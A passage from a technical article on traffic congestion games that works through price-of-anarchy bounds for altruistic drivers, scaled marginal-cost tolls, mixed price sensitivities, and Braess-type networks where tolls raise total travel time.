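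Total latency may also stay constant as α rises. Suppose Pigou's wide road takes 3/2 instead of 1. An altruist perceives the narrow road's latency as (1 + α)·f, which is at most 3/2 when α ≤ 1/2, so everyone stays on it and total latency is 1. Above α = 1/2, drivers begin to leave, and total latency falls to its optimum of 15/16 at α = 1. Milchtaich proved that with polynomial latencies, the range of α from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, and total latency is either constant or strictly decreasing on each.

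### Tolls that are too small or too large

Since α = κs, the theorem also covers a uniform population that pays a marginal-cost toll. As the authority raises the toll scale κ from 0 to the correct value 1/s, total latency never increases on any network. An authority that knows only that s lies between 2 and 3 can therefore charge κ = 1/3 without risk of increasing total latency. A toll below the correct value may have no effect, as in the example with the slower wide road, where tolls up to half the correct value change nothing.

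Above κ = 1/s, the factors 1 − α₁ and 1 − α₂ in the proof are negative, and the inequality reverses. With convex latency functions, total latency therefore never falls as the authority raises the toll beyond the correct level, and it can exceed the total with no toll. For example, suppose the wide road takes 8/3. Without a toll, everyone uses the narrow road, which is optimal and gives a total latency of 1. The correct toll leaves this unchanged. At three times the correct toll, the narrow road costs 4f, so a third of the drivers switch to the wide road, and total latency rises to 4/3.

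For affine latencies, Meir and Parkes, in *When are Marginal Congestion Tolls Optimal?*, bound the ratio to the optimum by (1 + κs)²/(4κs) when κs is at least 1. The bound is 9/8 at twice the correct toll and 4/3 at three times, so the example above is as bad as an affine network can be. With no toll, the worst ratio is also 4/3. An authority can therefore charge up to three times the correct toll before its worst case is worse than with no toll, although on a particular network, such as this one, a smaller excess does harm.

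### How far from the optimum an undersized toll leaves traffic

The same potential shows how much inefficiency can remain. The area under a rising curve is at most the rectangle around it, so Φ₀ lies between 0 and L, and Φ_α lies between α·L and L. If x is the Nash flow and o the optimal flow, then

α·L(x) ≤ Φ_α(x) ≤ Φ_α(o) ≤ L(o).

The middle step holds because x minimizes Φ_α. Dividing by α shows that the price of anarchy is at most 1/α. Chen and Kempe first established this bound, and Chen and colleagues give this short proof. Without a toll, the price of anarchy over all latency functions is infinite, but a toll at a tenth of the correct level limits it to 10.

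A sharper bound comes from treating each road separately. Let c(f) = ℓ(f) + α·f·ℓ'(f) be the altruist's cost, and let σ be the smallest number for which

g·ℓ(g) ≥ f·ℓ(f)/σ + c(f)·(g − f)

at all flows f and g and for every latency function in the class. When f is the Nash flow and g the optimal flow, the last term is nonnegative in total, because drivers in the Nash flow already use the routes that are cheapest for them. Summing over roads gives L(f) ≤ σ·L(g), so the price of anarchy is at most σ.

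We can work σ out for the latency function ℓ(f) = f. Writing g = t·f and dividing by f² turns the condition into

t² + (1 + α)(1 − t) ≥ 1/σ.

The left side is smallest at t = (1 + α)/2, where it equals (1 + α)(3 − α)/4. Hence

σ = 4/(3 + 2α − α²).

A different slope cancels out, and a constant travel time only brings the ratio closer to 1, so this is the bound for all affine latencies. For polynomials of degree at most k with nonnegative coefficients, the same calculation gives

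1 / [1 + αk − k·q^(1 + 1/k)], where q = (1 + αk)/(1 + k).

Two roads are enough to attain this bound. The narrow road has latency f^k, and the wide one has constant latency 1 + αk, which equals an altruist's perceived cost of the narrow road when everyone is on it. All drivers therefore take the narrow road, and the total latency is 1. The optimal flow puts only a fraction q^(1/k) of drivers there, and its total latency is the expression in square brackets. With k = 1 and α = 1/2, the wide road has latency 3/2, as in the earlier example, and the ratio is 16/15.

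| α (or κs) | Affine | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Limit for high degrees | 1/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.626 | 2.151 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 0.1 | 1.254 | 1.441 | 1.709 | 3.028 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1.164 | 1.261 | 1.374 | 1.676 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.067 | 1.097 | 1.126 | 1.181 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.016 | 1.022 | 1.027 | 1.035 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Half the correct toll thus brings an affine network within 7 per cent of the optimum, and a network with polynomial latencies of any degree within about 18 per cent. The wide road in the worst-case network takes 1 + αk, which depends on α, so each row of the table describes different networks. The falling numbers alone therefore don't prove that a given network improves as α rises. That requires Milchtaich's theorem, which applies to a fixed network as α changes.

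The column of limits corrects an error in the literature. Chen and Kempe, and later Chen and colleagues, stated that the exact value tends to 1/α as the degree grows. Milchtaich points out that the limit is

1/(α·(1 − ln α)).

Since 1 + αk = (1 + k)·q, the expression in square brackets equals q − k·q·(q^(1/k) − 1). As k grows, q tends to α and k·(q^(1/k) − 1) tends to ln α, so the expression tends to α − α·ln α. At α = 0.5, this is about 0.847, and its reciprocal gives a limit of 1.18 rather than 2.

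The bound of 1/α still holds, and non-polynomial latency functions can come close to it. Suppose the narrow road takes no time until it is 99 per cent full, and then its travel time rises linearly to 1 when it is completely full. The slope at the end is 100, so drivers with α = 1/2 perceive a cost of 51 when everybody uses it. If the wide road takes 51, they all stay on the narrow road, for a total of 1. Sending 1 per cent of them to the wide road would cut the total to 0.51, so the ratio is 1.96. Steeper slopes bring the ratio as close to 2 as we like. The better guarantee for undersized tolls therefore requires delays that grow as smoothly as a polynomial.

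### Drivers large enough to affect delays alone

With finitely many drivers of equal size, the potential of a uniform population is still a weighted average of the selfish potential and total latency. However, a Nash flow no longer has to minimize this potential. Each driver can only move as a whole, so a flow may be stable because no single move lowers the potential, even though two moves together would.

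In an example from Milchtaich, each of two players needs either resource A alone or any two of B, C and D. When t players use a resource, A costs each of them t + 9, B costs t + 2.5, and C and D cost 2t + 1 each. In the best arrangement, both players use B, one adds C and the other adds D, for a total cost of 15. Suppose instead that one player has A, at a cost of 10, while the other has C and D, at a cost of 6. The first player could save 1.5 by switching to B and C, but this would cost the other player 2. A selfish player switches anyway, the other then moves from C to B to reduce their own cost, and they reach the best arrangement. If α is 0.75 or more, the first player keeps A out of consideration for the other, and the total remains at 16.

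The worst equilibrium can get worse as altruism rises. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that with affine costs the price of anarchy for players with equal altruism α is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), which rises from 5/2 for selfish players to 3 for full altruists. Chen and colleagues found a three-player game that attains this value. The bound for the best equilibrium improves with altruism. When costs are linear, its total cost is at most 2/(1 + α) times the optimum, so it is optimal at full altruism.

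Tolls inherit the problem. The marginal-cost toll for a driver who shares a road with x − 1 others is (x − 1)·[ℓ(x) − ℓ(x − 1)]. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* compares its price of anarchy with that of no toll and of the best locally computed toll:

| Highest degree | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best locally computed toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.10 |
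| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 15.55 |

So a locally computed toll can help even here, but it needs a different formula. *Robustness of Incentive Mechanisms Against System Misspecification in Congestion Games* (Chiu and Ferguson, 2025) adds that sufficiently small errors in the latency functions used to compute such a toll create no new equilibria.

The paper on optimal taxes also has an affine example with two drivers in which the marginal-cost toll raises total travel time in the worst equilibrium from 2 to 6. In one layout with these totals, each driver can take a direct road to a shared destination, or a detour over two further roads to the other driver's starting point and then down the other's direct road. Every road takes x minutes when x drivers use it. If both take the detour, each is alone on three roads, so each travels for 3 minutes and pays no toll. A driver who switched to the direct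 road would have to share it, travelling for 2 minutes and paying a toll of 1. Neither driver therefore gains by switching, though either would save a minute by doing so if there were no toll.

This trap disappears if we replace the driver at each starting point with a large number N of drivers and let a road with x drivers take x/N minutes. If everyone takes the detour, each driver pays a toll of almost 1 on each of the three roads, for a perceived cost of about 6. The direct road has a perceived cost of about 2, so drivers return to it.

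Meir and Parkes prove that something similar happens on every fixed network. As the number of drivers grows, each makes up less of the traffic and has less effect on the delay on any road. The equilibrium conditions therefore approach those of the continuum, with an error that shrinks relative to total latency. For any margin, say 1 per cent, there is a number of drivers beyond which every equilibrium under the marginal-cost toll is within that margin of the optimum. Their affine bounds for tolls that are too small or too large also hold to within any chosen margin once there are enough drivers. The figures in the table above do not shrink, because they are worst cases over all networks, and the worst network can grow along with the number of drivers.

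Milchtaich found two further cases in which more altruism does no harm even though players are of noticeable size. The first depends on the network's shape. Suppose drivers of equal size share an origin and a destination, and any traffic pattern can be turned into any other by moving drivers one at a time, without any road's flow both rising and falling along the way. Every equilibrium then minimizes the potential, and if marginal costs never decrease with flow, more altruism never raises total latency. Parallel networks and the network of Braess's paradox both allow such moves.

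The other case is a fleet that can divide its traffic among several routes. If latencies are affine and each fleet weighs its own cost against everyone's with the same α, total latency never rises as α increases. The price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 + α) + 1/2, which falls from 3/2 to 1 as α goes from 0 to 1. The obstacle in the two-player examples is therefore that players cannot split their traffic, not that they are large. A delivery company with hundreds of vans is closer to this model than to one huge vehicle.

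### Travellers who differ

In a 2001 Stockholm survey, drivers valued a minute at 0.98 kronor on trips to work or school, 3.30 on business trips and 0.19 on other trips. If the authority charges 0.19 kronor per minute of delay caused, so that nobody's effective altruism α exceeds 1, drivers on other trips have α = 1, commuters about 0.19 and business travellers about 0.06. The potential function for a uniform population weights total latency by α, but no single α describes all these drivers.

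In *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Potential Functions*, Farokhi, Krichene and colleagues (2013) study when a population with several types of driver has a potential function. An older sufficient condition requires that, on every road, one more driver of the first type raises the second type's cost by as much as one more driver of the second type raises the first's. Drivers with different levels of altruism violate this condition. On Pigou's narrow road the cost is (1 + α)·f, so an extra unit of traffic of either type adds 1.25 to the cost of a driver with α = 1/4 and 2 to the cost of a full altruist (α = 1).

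Farokhi and colleagues note that the condition can depend on the units in which we measure costs. If we divide each driver's costs by 1 + α, as in the potential for slowdown-averse drivers, extra traffic adds 1 for both types. A mixed population can therefore have a potential, at least when all roads have the same exponent.

Even then, the proof about rising altruism fails. With affine latencies, if one group becomes more altruistic, the rescaled potential gives less weight to the empty-road time b for that group alone. This isn't equivalent to giving total latency more weight, so the subtraction that left only L in the uniform case now leaves other terms too. On some networks the conclusion is also false, and a partly altruistic population does worse than a selfish one.

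For two types, Farokhi and colleagues show that the price of anarchy is at most 2 if the latencies are affine and a convex potential exists. But their social cost is the sum of what drivers perceive, including any tolls they pay, so the bound does not directly limit travel time. Milchtaich does not address differing altruism levels, and Meir and Parkes call differing sensitivities an important challenge for their results on large finite populations.

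## Worst-case bounds for mixed sensitivities on parallel roads

The equal mix of sensitivities 1/2 and 2 reached the optimal flow on Pigou's roads, even though no traveller gave the toll the right weight. To find which populations reach this flow, suppose the toll scale is 1, so the toll on the narrow road is f. A traveller with price sensitivity s compares a cost of (1 + s)·f on the narrow road with 1 on the wide one. At the optimal flow, f = 1/2, the narrow road costs (1 + s)/2. Travellers with s below 1 therefore prefer the narrow road, those with s above 1 prefer the wide one, and those with s = 1 are indifferent.

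Each road carries half of the traffic at the optimum. The optimal flow is therefore a Nash flow exactly when 1 is a median of the sensitivities, meaning that at most half of the travellers have s below 1 and at most half have s above 1. At toll scale κ, 1/κ must be a median instead.

### The pivotal traveller

If half the travellers have s = 0.5 and half have s = 1.5, every number from 0.5 to 1.5 is a median, including 1, and the toll produces the optimal total latency of 0.75. If 60 per cent have s = 0 and 40 per cent have s = 1, the median is 0. The 60 per cent ignore the toll and take the narrow road, where the latency is then 0.6. The others would face a cost of 1.2 there, so they take the wide road. Total latency is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76.

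The average sensitivity does not determine the outcome. If the 40 per cent had s = 2.5 instead of 1, the average would be exactly 1, but they would still take the wide road and total latency would still be 0.76. If half the travellers have s = 0 and half have s = 1, the average is 0.5, yet the flow is optimal.

We can find the flow for any population by lining the travellers up from least to most sensitive and sending them onto the narrow road in that order until the next traveller would find it no better than the wide one. That traveller is pivotal. Changing anyone else's sensitivity doesn't affect the flow, as long as they stay on the same side of the pivotal traveller. If sensitivities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, for example, the traveller at position f in the line has s = f, so the flow settles where (1 + f)·f = 1, which gives f = 0.618 and a total latency of 0.764.

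A mixed population on two roads therefore always produces the same flow as some uniform population. In the example with 60 and 40 per cent, a uniform population with s = 2/3 would also produce the flow of 0.6.

The position of the pivotal traveller depends on the roads. If the wide road takes 3/2 instead of 1, the optimal flow puts three quarters of the traffic on the narrow road, so the traveller three quarters of the way along the line must have s = 1. The population split equally between 0.5 and 1.5 no longer meets this condition. It puts only 0.6 of the traffic on the narrow road, and total latency is 0.96 instead of the optimal 0.94. So a toll scale that suits a population on one pair of roads can be wrong for the same people on another pair.

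### Three or more roads

With three roads, the optimal flow is harder to reach. At that flow, the marginal cost ℓ + f·ℓ' is the same on every road in use, so a road with a higher toll has a shorter travel time. Travellers with s below 1 prefer the road with the highest toll, those with s above 1 prefer the one with the lowest, and only those with s exactly 1 are willing to use a road with a toll in between.

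For example, suppose one unit of traffic has a choice of three roads with latencies f, f + 1/2 and 1, where f is the flow on the road. The optimal flow puts 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the traffic on them, with tolls of 1/2, 1/4 and 0. In the population split equally between price sensitivities s = 0.5 and s = 1.5, nobody would choose the middle road at these tolls, and the flow settles at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 instead. Total latency is then 0.69, only slightly above the optimum of 0.6875, compared with 0.75 without a toll.

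Meir and Parkes (2014), in *Playing the Wrong Game*, prove that on parallel roads nobody's perceived cost, meaning time plus weighted toll, is higher than it would be if everyone had that person's sensitivity. If it were higher, every road that the uniform population uses would have to carry more traffic in the mixed population, which is impossible because the total amount of traffic is the same.

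The result extends to series-parallel networks, which consist of roads joined end to end or side by side. On these networks, Meir and Parkes also bound total latency by a constant times the average of the guarantees for uniform populations. With affine latencies the constant is about 5, so this bound is weaker than the 4/3 that holds without tolls. On parallel roads, a theorem about altruists gives a much stronger bound.

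### A bound for any mix of altruism levels

Chen and colleagues start from the worst-case ratios for uniform populations. Let σ(α) be the price of anarchy when everybody has altruism level α, for some class of convex latency functions that stays the same when we add a constant travel time to a road. If a fraction pᵢ of the travellers has altruism level αᵢ, the price of anarchy on parallel roads is at most

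1 / Σ [pᵢ/σ(αᵢ)].

This is the harmonic mean of the uniform values, weighted by group size. Substituting α = κs gives a bound for tolls, provided κs is at most 1 for every traveller.

Suppose half of the travellers have price sensitivity s = 1/2, half have s = 2, and the toll scale is 1/2. Their altruism levels are then 1/4 and 1. For affine latencies, the worst-case ratio of total latency to the optimum is 1.164 if all travellers have the first level and 1 if all have the second. The harmonic mean of these ratios is 1.076, so total latency for the mixed population is within 8 per cent of the optimum on any set of parallel affine roads.

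Because σ(α) is at most 1/α, the harmonic mean is at most 1 divided by the average altruism level, or 1/(κ × average s) for tolls. This simpler bound is 1/0.625 = 1.6 in the example, which is weaker but holds for all convex latency functions. An authority needs only the average and highest sensitivities to use it, even though the average does not determine the flow.

#### How the proof works

Chen and colleagues prove the bound one group at a time. They first reduce the problem to flows in which each road carries a single type of traveller. If two types share a road, we can raise the lower altruism level to the higher one. The flow is still a Nash flow, and the bound only becomes tighter.

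The next step is to hold all traffic fixed except the least altruistic group. This group behaves like a uniform population on roads that the fixed traffic has slowed down, so the uniform bound applies to it. Repeating the step for the remaining groups gives a bound for each one. The combined bound weights each group by its share of total latency.

In a Nash flow, the least altruistic travellers use the quickest roads, because they care less than others about the delay they cause there. Their share of total latency is therefore at most their share of the traffic. Replacing the share of latency with the share of traffic gives the harmonic mean. The proof requires parallel roads so that the roads of one group can be separated from those of another.

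#### Why spread weakens the bound

For affine latencies, 1/σ(α) = (3 + 2α − α²)/4. Averaging this over the population turns the bound into

4 / (3 + 2m − m² − v),

where m is the average altruism level and v is its variance. For a given average, the bound is strongest when v = 0, in a uniform population. It is weakest when the variance is as large as possible, which happens when everyone is either a full altruist or an egoist.

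Chen and colleagues prove the same ranking for other latency functions. It holds because 1/σ(α) is concave in α, so spreading out the altruism levels can only lower its average. The function is concave because each pair of flows that σ compares gives a ratio that is linear in α, and 1/σ(α) is the smallest of these ratios at each α.

| Average altruism level | Uniform population, affine | Altruists and egoists only, affine | Any mix, all convex latencies |
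|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.254 | 1.290 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1.164 | 1.231 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.067 | 1.143 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.016 | 1.067 | 1.333 |

These are upper bounds, so they do not show that a mixed population does worse than a uniform one on every network. On Pigou's original roads, the mixed population does better. With an average sensitivity of 0.5, an equal mix of altruists and egoists produces the optimal flow, while a uniform population has a total latency of 0.78.

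The affine figures for altruists and egoists are exact worst cases. Suppose half of the travellers are egoists and the wide road takes 1/2 instead of 1. The egoists fill the narrow road until it also takes 1/2, and the altruists take the wide one. Everyone's travel time is 1/2, the same as if all were selfish. The optimal flow puts a quarter of the traffic on the narrow road, for a total of 7/16, so the ratio is 8/7, or 1.143. The altruists don't reduce the total travel time here because the egoists alone overfill the narrow road.

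For other mixes, the bound is generally not exact, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. When half of the travellers have α = 1/4 and half have α = 1, the bound is 1.076. If the narrow road has latency f and the wide one has a constant latency, the highest ratio is 1.067, reached when that constant is 0.625. The less altruistic half then has a latency of only 0.5, so it accounts for less than half of the total latency, and the proof overstates its contribution.

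Since a fleet's controller can copy the altruists' routes, the theorem also bounds what a fleet can achieve. For affine latencies, the bound is 4/(3 + λ) when the fleet makes up a fraction λ of the traffic. An earlier bound by Chaitanya Swamy used the arithmetic mean of the values for selfish and altruistic drivers, which is never lower than the harmonic mean used here. For a fleet with half of the traffic, the new bound is 1.143 and the old one 1.167. But the new proof doesn't give the controller a way to compute the routes.

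### The best toll scale when the authority knows only a range

To compute the harmonic mean, the authority must know the mix of sensitivities. Brown and Marden assume it knows only a lower limit S_L and an upper limit S_U. They look for the toll scale with the best worst case on parallel affine roads where every road carries some traffic without tolls.

On Pigou's roads the answer takes a few lines. Let everybody have the same sensitivity and write β for κs. As before, the flow on the narrow road is 1/(1 + β), so total latency is

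1 − β/(1 + β)².

Replacing β with 1/β leaves this expression unchanged, which is why charging double the correct toll did the same harm as charging half of it. Total latency is lowest at β = 1 and rises as β moves away from 1 in either direction.

As s ranges from S_L to S_U, β ranges from κS_L to κS_U. The worst case is at one of the two ends. Raising κ improves the lower end and worsens the upper end, so the best choice makes them equally bad. This requires κS_L = 1/(κS_U), or

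κ = 1/√(S_L·S_U).

The best toll scale κ is therefore the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the two sensitivity limits. With sensitivities between 1/2 and 2, κ is 1, and the worst total latency is 0.778, or 1.037 times the optimum. If the authority used the arithmetic mean instead, κ would be 0.8, and the least sensitive population would have a total latency 1.061 times the optimum.

#### From two roads to many

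In *Social Coordination in Unknown Price-Sensitive Populations*, Brown and Marden first extended this result to uniform populations on larger networks where all routes carry traffic. For parallel roads, the perceived cost (1 + β)·a·f + b is the same on every road, so each road's flow is a fixed amount plus a multiple of z = 1/(1 + β).

Total latency is then a quadratic function of z. The correct toll corresponds to z = 1/2 and minimizes total latency, so the parabola is symmetric about that point. We can therefore write total latency as

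L₀ − Θ·β/(1 + β)²,

where L₀ is the total without a toll and Θ is a nonnegative number that depends on the roads. Every positive toll scale thus reduces total latency unless the untolled flow is already optimal. Even an enormous toll does no harm under this assumption. On Pigou's roads, it moves almost everyone to the wide road, and total latency approaches 1, the same as with no toll.

The optimum is L₀ − Θ/4, and L₀ is at most 4/3 of the optimum on affine roads. Hence Θ is at most L₀, and the ratio is highest when the two are equal, as on Pigou's roads. Writing q = S_L/S_U, the price of anarchy at the best toll scale is

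(4/3)·[1 − √q/(1 + √q)²].

If the highest sensitivity is ten times the lowest, this is 1.09. The earlier paper's text gives 1.083 for the same case, but its formula also yields 1.09.

The loss is very small when travellers' values of time fall within a narrow range. The two federal values, $21.80 and $28.20 an hour, have a geometric mean of $24.79, or about 41 cents a minute. If all travellers' values lay between the two, charging travellers 41 cents for each minute of delay they caused would keep total latency within 0.14 per cent of the optimum under these assumptions.

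#### Why mixed populations are no worse

On two roads, a mixed population produces the same flow as a uniform one with the pivotal traveller's sensitivity, which lies between S_L and S_U. A mixed population therefore cannot do worse than the worst uniform population with a sensitivity in that range.

Brown and Marden order the n roads by b, their travel time when empty, and show that the least sensitive travellers use the roads with the lowest b. A pivotal traveller, with sensitivity sᵢ, would be indifferent between two neighbouring roads in this order, so there are n − 1 pivotal travellers. If zᵢ = 1/(1 + κsᵢ), the flows are linear in the zᵢ, and total latency is a convex quadratic function of them.

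A convex function over a region with flat sides and corners reaches its maximum at a corner. Here, a corner is a case in which every pivotal traveller has sensitivity S_L or S_U. At toll scales up to 1/√(S_L·S_U), changing all the S_U travellers to S_L never lowers total latency, so the worst case is a uniform population at S_L. The best toll scale for an unknown uniform population is therefore also the best for an unknown mixed one.

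The theorem ranks only scaled marginal-cost tolls. Other locally computed tolls might do better, and Brown and Marden left open which is best for general networks and latency functions.

#### Paying travellers instead of charging them

An authority can also pay people to use the wide road. If everyone has s = 1, a payment of 1/2 on Pigou's wide road produces the optimal flow, as does a toll of f on the narrow road. But *Carrots or Sticks?* (Ferguson, Brown and Marden, 2019) shows that a subsidy is less robust than an equivalent toll when travellers differ in price sensitivity.

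Under the subsidy, a traveller compares f with 1 − s/2. Dividing both by 1 − s/2 shows that the traveller behaves like an altruist with α = s/(2 − s). Sensitivities of 0.5 and 1.5 become altruism levels of 1/3 and 3 under the subsidy, whereas under the toll the levels are 0.5 and 1.5. If three quarters of the travellers have s = 0.5 and the rest have s = 1.5, total latency is 0.81 with the subsidy and 0.78 with the toll.

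Subsidies have an advantage over tolls when all travellers are equally sensitive to price and the authority limits each toll or subsidy to some fraction of a road's travel time. Ferguson and colleagues show that for affine roads the optimal subsidy never exceeds half of the travel time, while the optimal toll can equal all of it.

### Tolls that never do harm on parallel roads

The geometric-mean toll gives highly sensitive travellers an effective altruism β above 1, which can increase total latency when the optimal routing leaves some roads empty. In *Avoiding Perverse Incentives in Affine Congestion Games*, Brown and Marden use the example of Pigou's roads with half a unit of traffic. Without a toll, everyone takes the narrow road, which is optimal, and total latency is 1/4. At β = 3, the flow on the narrow road falls to 1/4, the rest of the traffic moves to the wide road, and total latency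 rises by 25% to 5/16. Any β above 1 increases total latency in this example.

To rule this out, the authority must keep everyone's α at or below 1, which requires

κ ≤ 1/S_U.

Brown and Marden describe the largest such toll as charging everyone as though they had sensitivity S_U. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* proves that the condition is also sufficient on parallel roads with convex latencies, so the toll does not raise total latency for any population whose sensitivities lie between the limits.

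The proof considers what happens when the most sensitive travellers become as insensitive as the least sensitive ones. In a Nash flow, less sensitive travellers use roads with shorter travel times and higher tolls. If nobody's α exceeds 1, those roads also have higher marginal costs, because ℓ + α·f·ℓ' is the same on both roads for a traveller who is indifferent between them. The marginal cost, ℓ + f·ℓ', exceeds this by (1 − α)·f·ℓ', which is larger on the road with the higher toll.

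Making sensitive travellers less sensitive therefore shifts traffic from roads with low marginal costs to roads with high ones, and total latency cannot fall. The worst population in the range is thus the one in which everyone has sensitivity S_L. Lowering that sensitivity to zero gives the flow with no toll, whose total latency is at least as high.

#### Which other tolls are harmless

*Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* also identifies every locally computed toll that can never do harm on parallel routes. They all have the form κ₁·ℓ + κ₂·f·ℓ', with κ₁ > −1/S_U and κ₂ between 0 and κ₁ + 1/S_U. The κ₁·ℓ term is a toll on travel time itself.

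To rule out other tolls, the proof uses small networks on which selfish drivers already produce the optimal flow. In one, drivers choose between a single road and a route of two stretches whose latencies add up to that of the single road. Traffic splits evenly without tolls, and a harmless toll must not change this split, so the tolls on the two stretches must add up to the toll on the single road. Similar examples determine the toll on roads with a constant travel time and on roads whose latency is a power of the flow.

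Without a toll on travel time, an authority that has no upper bound on the sensitivities can avoid harm only by setting κ₂ = 0. With such a toll, it can set κ₁ = κ₂, which keeps α = sκ₂/(1 + sκ₂) below 1 for every sensitivity s.

#### The price of caution

A harmless toll gives a weaker guarantee, because the least sensitive travellers hardly respond to it. With κ = 1/S_U, their altruism level is β = S_L/S_U, and everyone else's is at least as high. The harmonic mean is therefore no worse than the value for a uniform population at level β. That value is 4/(3 + 2β − β²) for affine roads. When β = 0.1, it is 1.25, compared with 1.33 for no toll and 1.09 for the geometric-mean toll.

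Adding the toll on travel time lowers the worst-case bound. For sensitivities between 1/2 and 2, the bound falls from 1.164 with the plain harmless toll to 1.067 with κ₁ = 1 and κ₂ = 3/2.

The harmlessness result still holds if travellers pass through several sets of parallel roads one after another, because they can choose separately at each set. It does not extend to networks in which routes overlap more freely.

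### Roads that are empty before the toll

The figure of 1.09 applies only if every road carries traffic before the toll. Brown and Marden call this a regularity condition that excludes badly designed networks. It does not exclude the worst case on Pigou's roads, where the wide road is empty without a toll but any extra traffic would use it.

The condition matters because a toll can send sensitive drivers to a road that is too slow to be worth using. When the highest sensitivity is ten times the lowest, the geometric-mean toll gives the most sensitive travellers β = √10, or about 3.16. The bound from Meir and Parkes for oversized tolls on affine networks is then 1.37, higher than the bound of 1.33 without a toll.

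Two roads are enough to reach this figure. The earlier example of three times the correct toll reaches it if the wide road takes 2.74 and all travellers have sensitivity S_U.

Brown and Marden suggest a very large toll on any such road, which would effectively remove it from the network. To do this, the authority would have to know which roads are empty. That depends on the other roads and on the amount of traffic, and locally computed tolls are supposed to work without this information. A slow road that is empty at midday might be useful at rush hour, so the extra toll would also have to change with demand.

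The table compares the guarantees for affine parallel roads. The column for empty roads gives the worst case over uniform populations and, on two roads, over mixed populations too.

| S_L/S_U | Geometric-mean toll, all roads in use | Geometric-mean toll, some roads may be empty | Harmless toll, κ = 1/S_U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.010 | 1.030 | 1.067 |
| 0.25 | 1.037 | 1.125 | 1.164 |
| 0.1 | 1.090 | 1.370 | 1.254 |
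| 0.058 | 1.125 | 1.602 | 1.285 |

If the lowest sensitivity is at least about 0.17 times the highest, the geometric-mean toll has the better worst-case bound, even if some roads may be empty. Unlike the harmless toll, it can still make a particular network worse than it was without a toll. With a wider range of sensitivities, the better choice depends on whether the authority can rule out empty roads.

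The last row corresponds to the Stockholm survey. If the range ran from the survey's lowest average value of a minute, 0.19 kronor, to its highest, 3.30 kronor, the harmless toll would charge 0.19 kronor per minute of delay caused, and the geometric-mean toll would charge 0.79. The geometric-mean toll would reduce the worst-case excess over the optimum from 29 to 13 per cent if all roads were in use beforehand. If some roads were empty beforehand, the excess under this toll could reach 60 per cent.

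## Networks on which the toll makes traffic worse

On parallel roads, a marginal-cost toll never raises total latency if it keeps everyone's effective altruism α at or below 1. The same is true on every network if all travellers are equally sensitive to price. But when travellers' sensitivities differ and routes overlap, such a toll can raise total latency by a quarter.

*Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* measures this harm with a perversity index, defined as the largest ratio of total latency with the toll to total latency without it, over a class of networks and populations. An index of 1 means the toll never increases total latency in that class. The index cannot exceed the price of anarchy, because total latency without a toll is never below the optimum.

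### A Braess network beside a long road

In *Fundamental Limits of Locally-Computed Incentives in Network Routing*, Brown and Marden start from the network of Braess's paradox. The top route begins with its narrow stretch (latency f), and the bottom route begins with its wide stretch (always 1). A one-way shortcut, which takes no time, runs from the top route to the bottom one, so drivers can use both narrow stretches but not both wide ones. Brown and Marden add a separate long road from the origin to the destination, which always takes 3, and send two units of traffic through the network.

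Without a toll, one unit of traffic uses the top route and one uses the bottom route. Each narrow stretch then takes 1, so everyone's trip takes 2. The route through the shortcut would also take 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and any traffic on it would slow both narrow stretches, so nobody gains by using it. Total latency is 4, which is optimal.

Now suppose the authority charges the marginal-cost toll, which is f on each narrow stretch and zero elsewhere. Half of the travellers have price sensitivity s = 0 and half have s = 1. With one unit on each narrow stretch, the routes cost:

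| Route | Travel time | Toll | Cost if s = 0 | Cost if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Top or bottom | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Long road | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

With the toll, the untolled flow is still a Nash flow, but so is the flow in which all the sensitive travellers take the long road and all the insensitive ones take the shortcut. Each narrow stretch again carries one unit, so the costs in the table still hold and nobody gains by switching. Total latency is 1 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 5, 25 per cent higher than without the toll.

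Many Nash flows lie between these two. For any x from 0 to 1, x sensitive travellers can take the long road while x insensitive ones take the shortcut. Each narrow stretch still carries one unit, and total latency is 4 + x. One could therefore argue that traffic might settle at x = 0, where total latency is lowest.

Making the long road slightly faster, so that it takes 2.9, removes that possibility. The sensitive travellers would then use the top or bottom route only if its narrow stretch carried at most 0.95 units. But if either narrow stretch carried less than one unit, every insensitive traveller would choose a route that includes it, raising its flow to at least one. The only Nash flow therefore has the sensitive half on the long road and the insensitive half on the shortcut, with a total latency of 4.9. Without a toll, total latency is still 4, because nobody uses a road that takes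 2.9 when the other routes take 2.

If the long road instead takes 3.1, the untolled flow is the only Nash flow under the toll, so the toll does no harm.

### Altruists whose sacrifice is wasted

Since α = κs, the sensitive travellers at toll scale 1 behave like full altruists and the insensitive ones like selfish drivers. An altruist on the top route would travel for 2 and delay others on the narrow stretch by 1, so the route's marginal cost is 3. The long road takes 2.9 and using it delays nobody else, so the altruist chooses it.

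This would be a good choice if the other drivers stayed where they were. But as altruists leave the narrow stretches, selfish drivers move to the shortcut, where each uses two narrow stretches instead of one. They fill the space the altruists left, and their trips still take 2. The altruists' trips take 0.9 longer without making anyone else's shorter.

If the long road takes 2.9, total latency is 4 with no altruists, 4.45 when a quarter of the drivers are altruists, 4.9 when half are and about 4.45 when three quarters are. A fully altruistic population reaches the optimum of 3.995 by sending a twentieth of its traffic down the long road. Total latency falls below 4 only if more than 99.7 per cent of the drivers are altruists.

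A centrally managed fleet can also make traffic worse. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) studies roads shared by self-interested human drivers and altruistic autonomous vehicles. It shows that, when travel times are convex, autonomous vehicles that each choose altruistically reach the same equilibrium as a centrally managed fleet.

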